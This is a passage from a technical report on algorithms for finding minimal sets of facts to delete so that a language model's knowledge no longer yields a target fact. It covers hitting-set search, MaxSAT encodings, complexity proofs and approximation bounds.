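where C(n, k) is the number of k-subsets. There are 10,586,800 ways to choose three facts from 400, and the logarithm of this number is about 23.3, so every method needs at least 24 tests in the worst case. QuickXplain needs twice as many. More generally, C(n, k) is at least (n/k)ᵏ, so the lower bound is at least k log₂(n/k). QuickXplain's bound is therefore at most four times the lower bound if the support makes up no more than half of the facts, and the ratio approaches two as n grows relative to k.

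The counting argument gives a weak bound for large supports. If all n facts are needed, there is only one n-subset, so the lower bound is zero, but every method needs n tests to confirm that all n facts are necessary. To show that a fact x is necessary, a method has to test a set that lacks x but contains the rest of the support, and no single test can do this for two different facts.

Marques-Silva and colleagues propose a method whose number of tests grows at the same rate as QuickXplain's. It leaves out one fact, then two more, then four more, and so on until the target becomes underivable. It then finds the responsible fact by repeated halving, keeps it, and starts again by leaving out one fact. When every fact is needed, it makes about half as many tests as QuickXplain. It was also faster on competition problems about contradictory logical formulas, where QuickXplain did worse than most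 of the other methods. They attribute this partly to problems in which the minimal set contains most of the formulas that remain to be checked, which is not the case for a three-fact support among 400 facts.

### Finding many supports

An auditor who has found one support can look for another by leaving out one of its facts and shrinking what remains. The algorithm MARCO, by Liffiton and colleagues, makes this search systematic by tracking which combinations are still unexplored. In each round it picks an unexplored set of facts, called the seed, and tests it. If the seed yields the target, MARCO shrinks it to a support and rules out every set that contains this support. Otherwise, MARCO adds every fact it can without making the target derivable, then rules out every subset of the result. The facts outside the enlarged set form a minimal removal set. A logic solver picks the seeds using only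 the record of what MARCO has ruled out, so this step requires no tests.

Starting from the six facts that remain without t, and always taking as large a seed as possible, MARCO might proceed as follows:

| Round | Seed | Target derivable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h, f1, s, f2, b, f3 | Yes | Support {h, f1} |
| 2 | h, s, f2, b, f3 | Yes | Support {h, s, f2} |
| 3 | f1, s, f2, b, f3 | No | Removal set {h} |
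| 4 | h, f2, b, f3 | Yes | Support {h, b, f3} |
| 5 to 8 | h, one of s and f2, one of b and f3 | No | Four removal sets with three facts each |

After the eighth round, every subset is either ruled out as containing a support or known to be safe, and the search ends. MARCO never repeats a result, because it has already ruled out every seed that could lead to it. It also misses no support, because any support it has not yet found is itself an unexplored set.

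Older methods can take a very long time to report any supports. Liffiton and colleagues describe one, CAMUS, which computes all the minimal removal sets before deriving the supports from them. For Wyatt's family with ten siblings, it would have to find 1,025 removal sets before reporting the first of 12 supports. MARCO can report a support as soon as it has shrunk one seed, but it must also find all 1,025 removal sets to establish that there are only 12 supports.

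MergeXplain, developed for diagnosis by Shchekotykhin, Jannach and Schmitz (2015), extracts several supports in one run. It searches each half of the facts separately, then combines the remaining facts from both halves. If the combination still yields the target, some support has facts in both halves. MergeXplain finds one such support with QuickXplain's procedure, discards one of its facts from the first half, and tests again.

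The number of supports it finds depends on the order of the facts. With the six facts in their usual order, it finds {h, f1}, discards h and stops, because nothing yields the target without h. If h and f1 are swapped, it discards f1 instead and goes on to find {h, b, f3}. It misses {h, s, f2} in both orders. However, Shchekotykhin and colleagues prove that in its standard setting the supports it finds always include enough facts to build a minimal removal set, which is {h} in this example.

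### Free closures and costly queries

How much the number of tests matters depends on how much work each test takes. If the auditor has written rules, they only need to query the model about individual facts. They probe each of the 400 facts, list those the model holds, and do the rest by forward chaining on that list. Computing another closure then takes little computer time and no further queries. In this case, labels are the natural choice as long as they stay short, because a single run produces the supports of every conclusion. If the labels grow too long, the auditor can switch to MARCO with the deletion method.

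Written rules also make it easier to shrink the set. When forward chaining reaches the target, the program can trace one derivation back to the listed facts it used and drop all the others. Marques-Silva and colleagues call a general form of this technique certificate refinement. If the derivation used ten facts, the deletion method needs ten more tests instead of 400.

When nobody can write down the rules and a language model has to judge whether a set of facts gives the target away, every test is a query that takes time and money. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses QuickXplain with such a judge and treats the number of queries as the main cost. Finding 20 supports of three facts each among 400 facts would take up to about 960 queries with 20 runs of QuickXplain, compared with 8,000 with the deletion method. MergeXplain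 can also save waiting time by searching the two halves in parallel.

When queries take a lot of time or compute, an auditor will usually have to stop MARCO before it has found every support. The supports found by then are genuine if the test is reliable, but deleting a set that hits all of them may still leave an undiscovered support intact. The auditor can check for this with one more test on the facts that would remain after the deletion.

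## Exact search for minimal removal sets

If the target is still derivable after a deletion, the remaining facts contain a support that the deletion left intact. An auditor can find one by discarding facts until every fact left is needed to derive the target. Two exact methods repeat this step. Reiter's hitting-set tree lists all the minimal removal sets, starting with the smallest. The implicit hitting-set loop finds one smallest removal set and proves that no smaller one exists.

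### Reiter's hitting-set tree

Each node of the tree stands for a set of deleted facts, and the root stands for deleting nothing. At each node, the search looks for a support among the facts that remain. If there is none, the node's set is a removal set, and the search marks the node with a tick. If there is one, the search labels the node with that support. For each fact in the support, it then draws an edge, labeled with that fact, to a new node where that fact is deleted too. A removal set must contain at least one fact from every support, so any removal set that extends the node's set must include the fact on at least one of these edges.

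Reiter treats every search for a support as extremely expensive, since it calls a theorem prover. Rodler (2019), in *Towards Optimizing Reiter's HS-Tree for Sequential Diagnosis*, lists the checks to make at each node, with the search last:

1. If the node's set contains the set of a ticked node, close the node. Nothing below it can be minimal.
2. If another node has the same set, reached by deleting the same facts in a different order, close this one.
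3. If a support that the search has already found shares no fact with the node's set, reuse it as the label.
4. Otherwise, search for a new support, for example with QuickXplain.

The search finishes each level before it starts the next (breadth-first order), so it finds smaller removal sets before larger ones. On the running example, it proceeds as follows:

| Deleted facts | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
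| none | Search | Support {t} |
| t | Search | Support {h, f1} |
| t, h | Search | No support: removal set |
| t, f1 | Search | Support {h, s, f2} |
| t, f1, h | Close | Contains {t, h} |
| t, f1, s | Search | Support {h, b, f3} |
| t, f1, f2 | Reuse | Support {h, b, f3} |
| t, f1, s, h | Close | Contains {t, h} |
| t, f1, s, b | Search | No support: removal set |
| t, f1, s, f3 | Search | No support: removal set |
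| t, f1, f2, h | Close | Contains {t, h} |
| t, f1, f2, b | Search | No support: removal set |
| t, f1, f2, f3 | Search | No support: removal set |

All five minimal removal sets appear, after nine searches at 13 nodes. The smallest, {t, h}, is found at the third node.

The following argument, derived here, shows that the tree finds every minimal removal set. The root's label is a support, so any minimal removal set D contains one of its facts, and we follow that fact's edge. Because D is minimal, the target is still derivable while we have deleted only part of D, so the next label is a support that contains none of the deleted facts. D must contain one of this support's facts too, and we follow its edge. After as many steps as D has facts, we reach a node whose set is D. The first closing rule cannot block this path, because no removal set lies strictly inside D. If the second rule closes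 a node on the path, we continue from the other node with the same set.

The search can also rank nodes by something other than size. Rodler describes a version that processes the most probable diagnoses first. For a removal audit, a natural choice is the number of facts that disappear from the closure, with ties broken in favour of smaller sets. Deleting more facts never brings any back, so this number cannot fall along a path, and the first tick still marks a removal set that removes the fewest facts from the closure. In the running example that is again {t, h}, which removes as many facts as {t, f1, s, b} but is smaller.

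If every support has at most three facts, level d of the tree has at most 3ᵈ nodes, which gives up to 88,573 nodes down to level 10 and about 21.5 million down to level 15. Some targets in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues need more than ten deletions, so the search has to go past level 10. Closing and reuse reduce the work, but breadth-first search still has to keep all unprocessed nodes in memory. A recursive version instead discards unpromising branches and rebuilds them if needed. Its memory use grows only linearly, and on real diagnosis problems it took about as long as Reiter's tree, which needed up to several orders of magnitude more memory.

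Rebuilding the tree is wasteful when the problem changes only slightly, for example when a developer adds a second target after the auditor has finished with the first. Each new minimal removal set is then either an old one or an old one with facts added, so much of the old tree is still useful. Rodler's DynamicHS, mentioned earlier, keeps the old tree and updates it. In 96 per cent of sessions on 20 real knowledge-base problems, DynamicHS took less time than building a new tree after each change. The median time saving across the test scenarios was 52 per cent, but it used more memory.

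### The error in Reiter's pruning rule

Reiter's original algorithm also accepts labels that are not minimal, because a theorem prover may return a conflict with superfluous members. If a later label is a proper subset of an earlier one, a pruning rule removes the edges for the superfluous members and everything below them. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (1989) that this rule can lose diagnoses.

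Their counterexample has five sets, written here with numbers: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {2}. The minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Suppose the root is labeled {1, 2}, so the tree has a branch for 1 and a branch for 2. In the first branch, the search finds the hitting set {1, 2}. In the second, it reaches the same set in the opposite order and closes that node. Deeper in the first branch, it then finds the set {2}, a proper subset of the root's label. This makes the root's edge for 1 superfluous, so the pruning rule removes the whole first branch, including the only node that recorded {1, 2}, and the algorithm returns only {2, 3}.

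The corrected algorithm uses a graph in which paths with the same set lead to one shared node. Pruning deletes a node only when no remaining path leads to it, so {1, 2} survives through the second branch. Greiner and colleagues also replace the pruned node's label with the smaller set, a step that Reiter's text mentions but the stated algorithm omits. Without this step, the root would lose both of its edges for the sets {1, 2}, {1} and {2}, and the algorithm would return nothing.

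As Rodler points out, the error cannot occur if every label is minimal, because no label is then a proper subset of another. An auditor who shrinks every set to a support can therefore use the simple tree, but one who saves time by using all the facts from a traced derivation as a label needs the corrected version.

### The implicit hitting-set loop

An auditor who needs only one smallest removal set doesn't have to grow a tree. The implicit hitting-set loop keeps a list of supports, which is empty at first, and repeats three steps:

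1. Compute a smallest hitting set H of the supports on the list.
2. Test whether the target is derivable from the facts outside H.
3. If it is not, stop and return H. If it is, shrink the facts outside H to a support, add this to the list and return to step 1.

*The Implicit Hitting Set Approach to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Moreno-Centeno and Karp, 2013) presents a general form of this method for problems with too many sets to list, and applies it to comparing genomes. The method requires only a procedure that checks whether a proposed hitting set hits every set and, if not, returns one that it misses. In a removal audit, steps 2 and 3 do this.

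In every round, the size of H is a lower bound on the size of any removal set. A removal set must hit all the supports, including those on the list, so it cannot have fewer facts than a smallest hitting set of the list. The bound never falls as the list grows, because any set that hits the longer list also hits the shorter one. When the loop stops, H is itself a removal set, so by the lower bound no removal set is smaller. The loop must stop because there are finitely many supports and none is added twice. H hits every support already on the list, while each new support lies entirely outside H.

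In the running example, the loop could go like this:

| Round | Smallest hitting set H of the list | Lower bound | Target derivable? | New support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | 0 | Yes | {t} |
| 2 | {t} | 1 | Yes | {h, f1} |
| 3 | {t, f1} | 2 | Yes | {h, s, f2} |
| 4 | {t, h} | 2 | No | |

In round 3, the loop could have chosen the equally small set {t, h} and stopped one round earlier. With either choice, it proves that two deletions are necessary and sufficient without finding the support {h, b, f3}.

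The savings are larger in the families from the previous sections. If Wyatt has ten siblings, the loop needs at most four rounds, even though there are 1,025 minimal removal sets. Any two supports other than {t} share only h, so once the loop has found {t} and two others, {t, h} is the only two-fact hitting set. In the chain of siblings with 99 stages, if a proposed set cuts one branch of a stage, the loop finds a support that uses the other branch. Neither branch of that stage can then hit both supports. The loop therefore makes this mistake at most once per stage and stops after at most 102 rounds. Both counts are derived here.

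No such limit holds in general. Davies and Bacchus, in *Solving MAXSAT by Solving a Sequence of Simpler SAT Instances* (2011), prove the loop correct for a problem described below and note that the number of rounds can be exponential. They expect it to work well only when it needs fairly few conflicts. Step 1 is also hard in itself. As *Empirical Evaluation of the Implicit Hitting Set Approach for Weighted CSPs* (2025) explains, every round requires solving an NP-hard optimisation problem, for which no known method is always fast.

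Davies and Bacchus avoid some of this work by first collecting as many conflicts as possible that share no members. Each of these conflicts needs its own deletion, so each raises the lower bound by one, and the hitting-set problem stays easy to solve. In the running example, {t} and {h, f1} are disjoint, which immediately gives a lower bound of two. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), each call to the hitting-set solver returns a lower bound along with the hitting set, so the loop can test a hitting set that may not be the smallest and still have a valid bound.

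If such a set passes the test, its size is an upper bound. *Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving* (2025) combines a search that raises the lower bound with one that reduces the upper bound. An interrupted audit therefore still produces a usable result, such as "between six and nine further facts must go", together with a removal set of nine facts.

### Finding one removal set directly

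Direct diagnosis finds a minimal removal set without finding any supports. The algorithms FastDiag and inverse QuickXplain do this by applying QuickXplain's list-splitting method to the facts that might be deleted. Each test checks whether deleting a certain set of these facts makes the target underivable.

Suppose t is already deleted and the other six facts are in their usual order, h, f1, s, f2, b, f3. The first test deletes h, f1 and s, which makes the target underivable, so f2, b and f3 can stay. The second deletes only h, which is also enough, so the procedure returns the removal set {t, h} after two tests. With the list reversed, the same procedure takes nine tests and returns {t, f1, f2, f3}, which is also minimal but twice as large. The procedure tends to delete facts near the start of the list, so an auditor should put the facts that the model most needs to keep at the end.

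Direct diagnosis has the same bound on the number of tests as the search for supports, with k now the size of the removal set. For four deletions among 400 facts, the bound is about 61 tests. However, direct diagnosis does not prove that the removal set it returns is the smallest. In the family with ten siblings, it can return a set of 12 facts when two would be enough. It still provides useful upper bounds for the implicit hitting-set loop.

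### Encodings for general-purpose solvers

An auditor can also hand the whole problem to existing software. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause, where a clause is a set of conditions joined by "or". In MaxSAT, clauses are either hard or soft, and the solver must satisfy every hard clause while violating as few soft ones as possible. *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2017) describes the usual encoding of a diagnosis problem, with the system description as hard clauses and "this component is healthy" as a soft clause for each component.

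For a removal audit, we can use one variable per fact, which is true if the fact is still in the closure after the deletion. Each instance of a rule becomes a hard clause, and so does the requirement that the target be false. In the running example, the hard clauses are

¬h ∨ ¬f1 ∨ t
¬s ∨ ¬f2 ∨ f1
¬b ∨ ¬f3 ∨ f1
¬t

The soft clauses are the seven facts. The best solution violates only two of them, by making t and h false, so t and h are the facts to delete. We can leave out the rule instances about Ana and Ben as Camila's children because nothing forbids those conclusions.

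The encoding doesn't distinguish between a fact that was kept and one that was deleted but can still be derived. This is harmless because a minimal removal set never contains a fact that can be derived from the remaining facts. Restoring such a fact would leave the closure unchanged, so there was no need to delete it.

A developer can give the soft clauses different weights to mark some facts as more valuable than others. Counting lost conclusions is harder. If "Ana is Camila's child" became another soft clause, the solver could set it to true even after deleting h, because the hard clauses specify when a conclusion must be true but not when it must be false. The encoding would need more clauses that allow a conclusion to be true only if something derives it. Recursive rules complicate this, since two "father" facts about siblings could each justify the other.

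A plain SAT solver can solve the same problem by checking whether a solution exists with no deletions, then with at most one, then with at most two, and so on until it finds one. In the running example, it first finds a solution when two deletions are allowed. Davies and Bacchus observe that these checks get harder as the limit grows, because SAT solvers are poor at counting. Their method, MaxHS, uses the implicit hitting-set loop to divide the work between two solvers. A SAT solver does the logical reasoning on subsets of the original clauses, and an integer programming solver computes the hitting sets.

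Integer programming means minimising a sum of whole-number variables subject to linear constraints. Here each fact gets a variable x that is 1 if the fact is deleted and 0 otherwise, and each known support adds one constraint. With all four supports known, the problem is to minimise the sum of the seven variables subject to

x_t ≥ 1
x_h + x_f1 ≥ 1
x_h + x_s + x_f2 ≥ 1
x_h + x_b + x_f3 ≥ 1

In an audit with written rules, forward chaining can replace the SAT solver. The test in each round is then always fast, and only the hitting-set problem remains hard.

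### Several targets at once

Developers often want to remove many facts. A removal set for several targets must hit every support of every target. Combining removal sets computed separately for each target also works, but may delete more than necessary. Suppose the developer wants to remove the facts that Wyatt and Ana are Camila's children. The second target has the single support {h, f2}, so deleting f2 is a smallest removal set for it. Adding f2 to {t, h} gives three deletions, although {t, h} alone removes both targets.

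Engineers face the same problem when a device or program fails several tests. Ignatiev and colleagues built 1,140 artificial problems with up to 300 failed tests each, in which a single pair of clauses explained every failure. Their version of the hitting-set loop solved all of them, taking about 0.1 seconds on the largest. Two programs that listed every diagnosis for each test separately solved only 177 and 185 of the problems within a limit of ten minutes per problem. The researchers designed the problems to expose this weakness, so the difference is weak evidence about typical cases.

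Another option in diagnosis is a single formula with one copy of the system per failed test, but it can grow to millions of clauses. Removal audits don't need the copies because all the targets concern the same list of facts, whereas a circuit receives different inputs in each test. One run of forward chaining shows which targets are still derivable.

### Measured running times

Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) ran the most recent large comparison, in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*. They created 12,147 faulty circuits by inserting 1 to 50 faults into circuits from ISCAS85, a standard collection with up to about 3,500 gates per circuit, and supplied 10 to 50 failed tests for each. With a limit of 30 minutes per circuit, the hitting-set loop found the smallest diagnoses for 80.1 per cent of the faulty circuits. Their own tool, which puts all the failed tests into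 one MaxSAT formula, found them for 73.8 per cent.

The same two basic approaches ranked in the opposite order on C programs written by students than on circuits. With an hour per program, the single formula succeeded on 70.4 per cent of 682 faulty programs and the loop on 55.0 per cent.

Orvalho and colleagues also measured whether shrinking each conflict to a minimal one helps. On the student programs that the loop solved, shrinking reduced the average number of rounds from 105 to 7, but it took about 98 per cent of the computing time, and the loop solved slightly fewer programs with it than without. *Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving*, by contrast, calls the corresponding step fundamental for weighted constraint problems, because it makes the lower bound rise faster. Whether to shrink depends on how long a test takes compared with a round. With written rules, a test is one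 run of forward chaining, and tracing the derivation has already discarded most of the facts, so shrinking should usually be worthwhile.

Formula size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for MaxSAT solvers in general. In the 2017 MaxSAT Evaluation, a regular competition, MaxHS solved a problem with more than 6 million variables and 13 million clauses in under 800 seconds. Both methods failed on many of the circuits above, whose formulas were far smaller.

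Debugging knowledge bases is closer to a removal audit, since the components are statements and the unwanted result is a conclusion. The evidence there is less encouraging about finding a complete list. Rodler reports a test of several debugging programs on faulty real-world knowledge bases. Most had serious performance problems, ran out of memory or missed faults, often because the search tree grew too large. A complete list can also be too long to read, as with the 1,782 minimal diagnoses mentioned earlier.

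These results suggest that when the rules are written down, finding a smallest removal set is realistic for lists of several hundred to a few thousand facts. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues, with 400 facts, is well within this range. Listing all the minimal removal sets is realistic only if there are at most a few thousand of them. If every test is a query to a language model, the number of queries limits the search to much smaller problems, since finding each new support can take dozens of queries.

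However, the circuit results may not carry over. A gate affects only the gates it is wired to, whereas a fact about a well-connected person can take part in many derivations, so supports could overlap in ways that force the loop through many more rounds. The search could also be faster, because supports of two or three facts are much smaller than many conflicts in circuits, and forward chaining is easier than the tests that a circuit requires. An auditor can check with little computation by running the loop on a few targets with a time limit and measuring the gap between the two bounds when it stops.

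## How hard the problem is and how well it can be approximated

No known method quickly finds a smallest removal set for every list of facts and rules. Wu and colleagues remark that computing recall exactly "can be NP-hard" and cite an algorithms textbook, but they do not prove it for their setting. This report derives a short proof for removal audits.

### Vertex covers as removal sets

A graph consists of vertices and of edges that each join two vertices. We can turn a graph into an audit with one fact for each vertex and one rule for each edge. The rule for an edge joining v and w is v ∧ w → t. The model holds all these facts and the target t.

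The supports are then {t} and one pair {v, w} for each edge, so a removal set must contain t and at least one end of every edge. A set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge is a vertex cover, so the removal sets are exactly the vertex covers with t added. For example, in a ring of five vertices, each vertex is an end of two edges. Two vertices cover at most four of the five edges, so the smallest vertex covers have three vertices and the smallest removal sets have four facts.

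Richard Karp proved in 1972 that finding a smallest vertex cover is NP-hard. Finding a smallest removal set is also NP-hard, because a fast method for it would find smallest vertex covers too. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates this kind of difficulty with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. An audit can encode this task with one fact per user and, for each pair of users who are not friends, a rule that derives the target from their two facts. Keeping 300 facts without making the target derivable then means finding 300 mutual friends. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster algorithm than trying all the groups. Whether such problems have fast algorithms is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

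In this proof, the number of rules grows with the graph, whereas an auditor usually has a fixed set of rules. A single fixed rule is enough to make the problem hard:

(X, member, Z) ∧ (Y, member, Z) ∧ (X, friend, Y) → (Z, includes, friends)

Suppose the model stores, for each vertex, the fact that it belongs to the same club and, for each edge, the fact that its two ends are friends. The target t is that two members of the club are friends. Apart from {t}, each support now consists of two memberships and a friendship. Each friendship is in only one support, so deleting either of that support's memberships instead hits the same support and possibly others. Some smallest removal set therefore contains only the target and memberships, and these memberships again form a smallest vertex cover.

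Other fixed rules are easier. For the three family rules of the running example, a minimum-cut computation finds a smallest removal set quickly.

The proof also settles the remark about recall, the largest share of any minimal removal set that a method removed. Suppose a method removed only the target. Every minimal removal set U* contains t, so the method removed exactly one of its facts, a share of 1/|U*|. This share is largest when U* is smallest, so

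recall = 1 / (size of a smallest removal set).

Recall is 1/2 in the running example and 1/4 for the ring of five vertices. A quick way to compute recall would also give the size of a smallest removal set, so computing recall is NP-hard even for this simplest kind of deletion.

### One removal set, a smallest one, or all of them

Finding one minimal removal set is easy. The deletion method does it with one run of forward chaining per fact. As with direct diagnosis, the result can be much larger than the smallest removal set.

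Finding a smallest removal set is NP-hard, as just shown. One run of forward chaining can check any proposed set of at most k facts, so the difficulty is in finding a set that passes or proving that none exists.

Listing all the minimal removal sets is a separate problem, which computer scientists call dualization when the complete list of supports is already known. A short list of supports can have an enormous number of minimal hitting sets, so they compare the running time with N, the combined length of the input and the output. An algorithm is output-polynomial if it takes at most some fixed power of N steps.

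Fredman and Khachiyan came close to this in 1996 with an algorithm that takes N^O(log N / log log N) steps. The exponent grows slowly. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, it is about 3.0 when N is a thousand and 4.6 when N is a million. The algorithm tests whether a list of minimal hitting sets is complete, and a version of it returns a missing set if it is not. Starting from an empty list, an auditor can therefore find r minimal removal sets with r + 1 tests.

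In *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, Elbassioni (2026) calls the exact complexity of this test an outstanding open question. The paper proves that both algorithms Fredman and Khachiyan published in 1996 need more than polynomially many steps on some inputs. The proof does not apply to other algorithms, and in practice Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms have run much faster than their theoretical limits.

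For two weeks in October 2026, there was stronger reason to believe that no output-polynomial algorithm exists. In *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026) translate 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula with at most three conditions per clause, into a question about hitting sets. They divide the variables into blocks and create one element for each way of setting the variables in a block. A hitting set with exactly one element per block describes a setting of all the variables. They pad the sets with further elements so that every other minimal hitting set is small enough to list in advance. This list is incomplete exactly when the formula has a solution.

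For a formula with n variables, the translated problem has size 2^O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)). An output-polynomial algorithm for dualization would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. This would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which most such lower bounds assumed. But OpenAI announced a 2^o(n) algorithm on 26 October, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another, with a proof in the proof checker Lean. ETH is therefore false, and the lower bound for dualization no longer has a basis. The translation remains valid and shows that an output-polynomial algorithm would solve 3-SAT within the specific bound above, which is stronger than the 2^o(n) bound needed to refute ETH.

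The refutation doesn't make audits faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into a computer. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical SAT solvers.

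### When the auditor has rules instead of supports

Dualization requires a complete list of supports. An auditor who has only the rules faces a harder problem, because deciding whether another minimal removal set exists besides the known ones is NP-hard. This is true even for Horn rules, in which a combination of facts yields a single conclusion, as in all the rules used so far. The proof below was constructed for this report.

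Take a formula with variables x₁, …, xₙ, where n is at least 2. For each variable xᵢ, the model holds two facts, pᵢ and qᵢ. Deleting pᵢ stands for making xᵢ true, and deleting qᵢ for making it false. The rules are these:

1. pᵢ → cᵢ and qᵢ → cᵢ, for each variable.
2. pᵢ ∧ qᵢ → z, for each variable.
3. One rule per clause that yields z if the model keeps all the facts for that clause. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes p₁ ∧ q₂ ∧ p₃ → z.
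4. c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ∧ z → t.

Every removal set contains t, so we leave it out of the count. Deleting both pᵢ and qᵢ for one variable makes cᵢ underivable, which gives n minimal removal sets that we can write down immediately. Any other minimal removal set leaves at least one of the two facts for every variable, so every cᵢ remains derivable and the set must block z. It must then delete exactly one fact per variable, by rule 2, and at least one fact from each clause, by rule 3. These deletions describe a solution of the formula. Conversely, every solution gives a minimal removal set, because restoring any deleted fact makes z derivable through rule 2. So a minimal removal set beyond the first n exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

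This does not contradict Fredman and Khachiyan's result, because their algorithm takes an explicit list of the supports as input. Here a support typically contains one fact for each variable and a second fact for one of them, so a formula with 20 variables can have about ten million supports.

### Removal sets that are nearly smallest

An auditor who cannot find a smallest removal set can still use a greedy method to find one with a guaranteed limit on its size. The method repeatedly deletes the fact that occurs in the most remaining supports. For m supports, it deletes at most 1 + ln m times as many facts as necessary. He et al. use the greedy method to repair contradictory sets of claims, and they derive this bound from the well-known bound for covering problems.

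To see why it holds, let k be the size of a smallest removal set. When j supports remain, those k facts together hit all of them, so at least one of the k facts hits at least j/k. The greedy method picks a fact that hits at least as many. Now divide the cost of each deletion equally among the supports that it hits, so that each of them pays at most k/j. Counting backwards, the last support to be hit pays at most k, the one before it at most k/2, and so on down to k/m for the first. The total number of deletions is therefore at most

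k (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) ≤ k (1 + ln m).

For 20 supports the factor is about 4.0, and for a thousand about 7.9. In the running example the greedy method finds the smallest set, since it deletes h, which hits three supports, and then t. It can also go wrong on a small list. Consider six supports made up of other facts:

{u, w, x}, {u, w, y}, {u, p}, {v, w, x}, {v, w, y} and {v, q}.

Deleting u and v hits all six sets. The greedy method starts by deleting w, which occurs in four of them, and then needs two more deletions to hit {u, p} and {v, q}. If it chooses u and v, deleting w was unnecessary, so an auditor should always finish by checking whether each deleted fact can be restored.

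Another method gives a better guarantee when supports are small. The auditor finds any support that is still intact, deletes all its facts, and repeats until the target is underivable. The supports found in this way share no facts, so at least one fact must be deleted for each. If each has at most d facts, the method deletes at most d times as many facts as necessary. In the running example, it might delete {t} and then {h, f1}, which is three facts instead of two. Restoring f1 afterwards reduces the deleted set to {t, h}.

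When each support contains at most three facts, the greedy method has a better bound than deleting whole supports only if there are at most seven supports. Deleting whole supports also does not require the auditor to have a list of them. A program such as QuickXplain can find a support among the remaining facts, and the search ends only when forward chaining confirms that none is left.

A developer who values some facts more than others can get the same factor d from the integer program in the previous section. If the variables can take any value from 0 to 1, not just 0 or 1, a solver can find the optimum quickly. The auditor then deletes every fact whose value is at least 1/d. Each support has at most d facts, and their values sum to at least 1, so at least one of them has a value of 1/d or more and is deleted. Raising those values to 1 multiplies the total cost by at most d. For the ring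 of five vertices, the optimum gives each vertex the value 1/2. Rounding deletes all five, although three are enough. No hitting set can have fewer vertices than the optimum's total of 2.5, so three is the minimum.

### How good an approximation can be

Both factors are essentially the best possible if P ≠ NP. For supports of any size, Dinur and Steurer proved in 2014 that finding a hitting set within a factor of (1 − ε) ln m of the smallest size is NP-hard for every fixed ε > 0. The greedy method achieves a factor of at most ln m + 1, so hardly any improvement is possible when there are many supports.

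For supports of at most d facts, the corresponding result depended until recently on the unique games conjecture. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that each value of one permits exactly one value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which almost all the constraints can be satisfied at once from games in which only a small fraction can. Khot and Regev showed that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to approximate a smallest hitting set of d-element sets within any constant factor below d.

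In October 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's proof of the conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists this proof as formalised in Lean, along with a separate proof that approximating vertex cover within any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, which does not use the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, by the conjecture, it is also NP-hard to improve even slightly on semidefinite programming, one of the field's main tools, for many optimisation problems.

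These results carry over to audits. We encode each d-element set as one rule with d facts on its left-hand side, just as we encoded each edge as one rule. The target adds one unavoidable deletion, but putting many separate copies of the same graph into one audit makes its effect on the ratio as small as we like. When a method has removed only the target, approximating recall within any fixed factor below two is therefore also NP-hard.

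These results concern the worst case. A fact collection could easily have a simpler structure than the graphs in the proofs, and the solvers in the previous section often found exact solutions to large problems.

### When few deletions are enough

If a small removal set exists, an auditor can find it exactly in reasonable time, even on a long list. To check whether k deletions are enough, we can build Reiter's tree down to level k. If every support has at most d facts, this tree has at most dᵏ branches, and one of them leads to a removal set if k deletions are enough.

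The target does not increase the number of branches, because {t} offers only one choice, and k can therefore count only the further deletions. For supports of three facts, the numbers are as follows, assuming one millisecond of computing per branch:

| Further deletions (k) | Branches (3ᵏ) | Time | Sets of k facts among 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 0.24 seconds | 8.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 59,049 | 59 seconds | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
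| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 40 days | 2.8 × 10³³ |

A problem that has an algorithm of this kind is called fixed-parameter tractable. The exponential part of the running time depends only on the parameters, here d and k, and the length of the list contributes only a polynomial factor. A list of 4,000 facts would need no more branches than a list of 400, although each branch would take longer.

Better algorithms reduce the number of branches. Niedermeier and Rossmanith published one in 2003 for sets of three elements, with a running time that grows as 2.27ᵏ. For 20 deletions, it needs about 13 million branches instead of 3.5 billion, which takes less than four hours at the same speed. Theorists used to cite the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as evidence that the exponent must grow in proportion to k, but that argument no longer has a basis either.

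Some deletions are forced and need no branching. In the running example, any two of the three supports besides {t} share only h. A removal set that keeps h needs a separate deletion for each of these supports, so if at most two further deletions are allowed, h must be one of them. In the family with ten siblings, eleven supports share only h in the same way, so h is forced for any limit up to ten.

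### Supports that overlap in a tree-like pattern

Even a problem that needs many deletions can be easy if the supports overlap in a simple way. Treewidth measures how complex the overlap is. A tree decomposition places the facts in overlapping groups, called bags, and connects the bags into a tree. Every support must fit inside some bag, and the bags that contain a given fact must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition.

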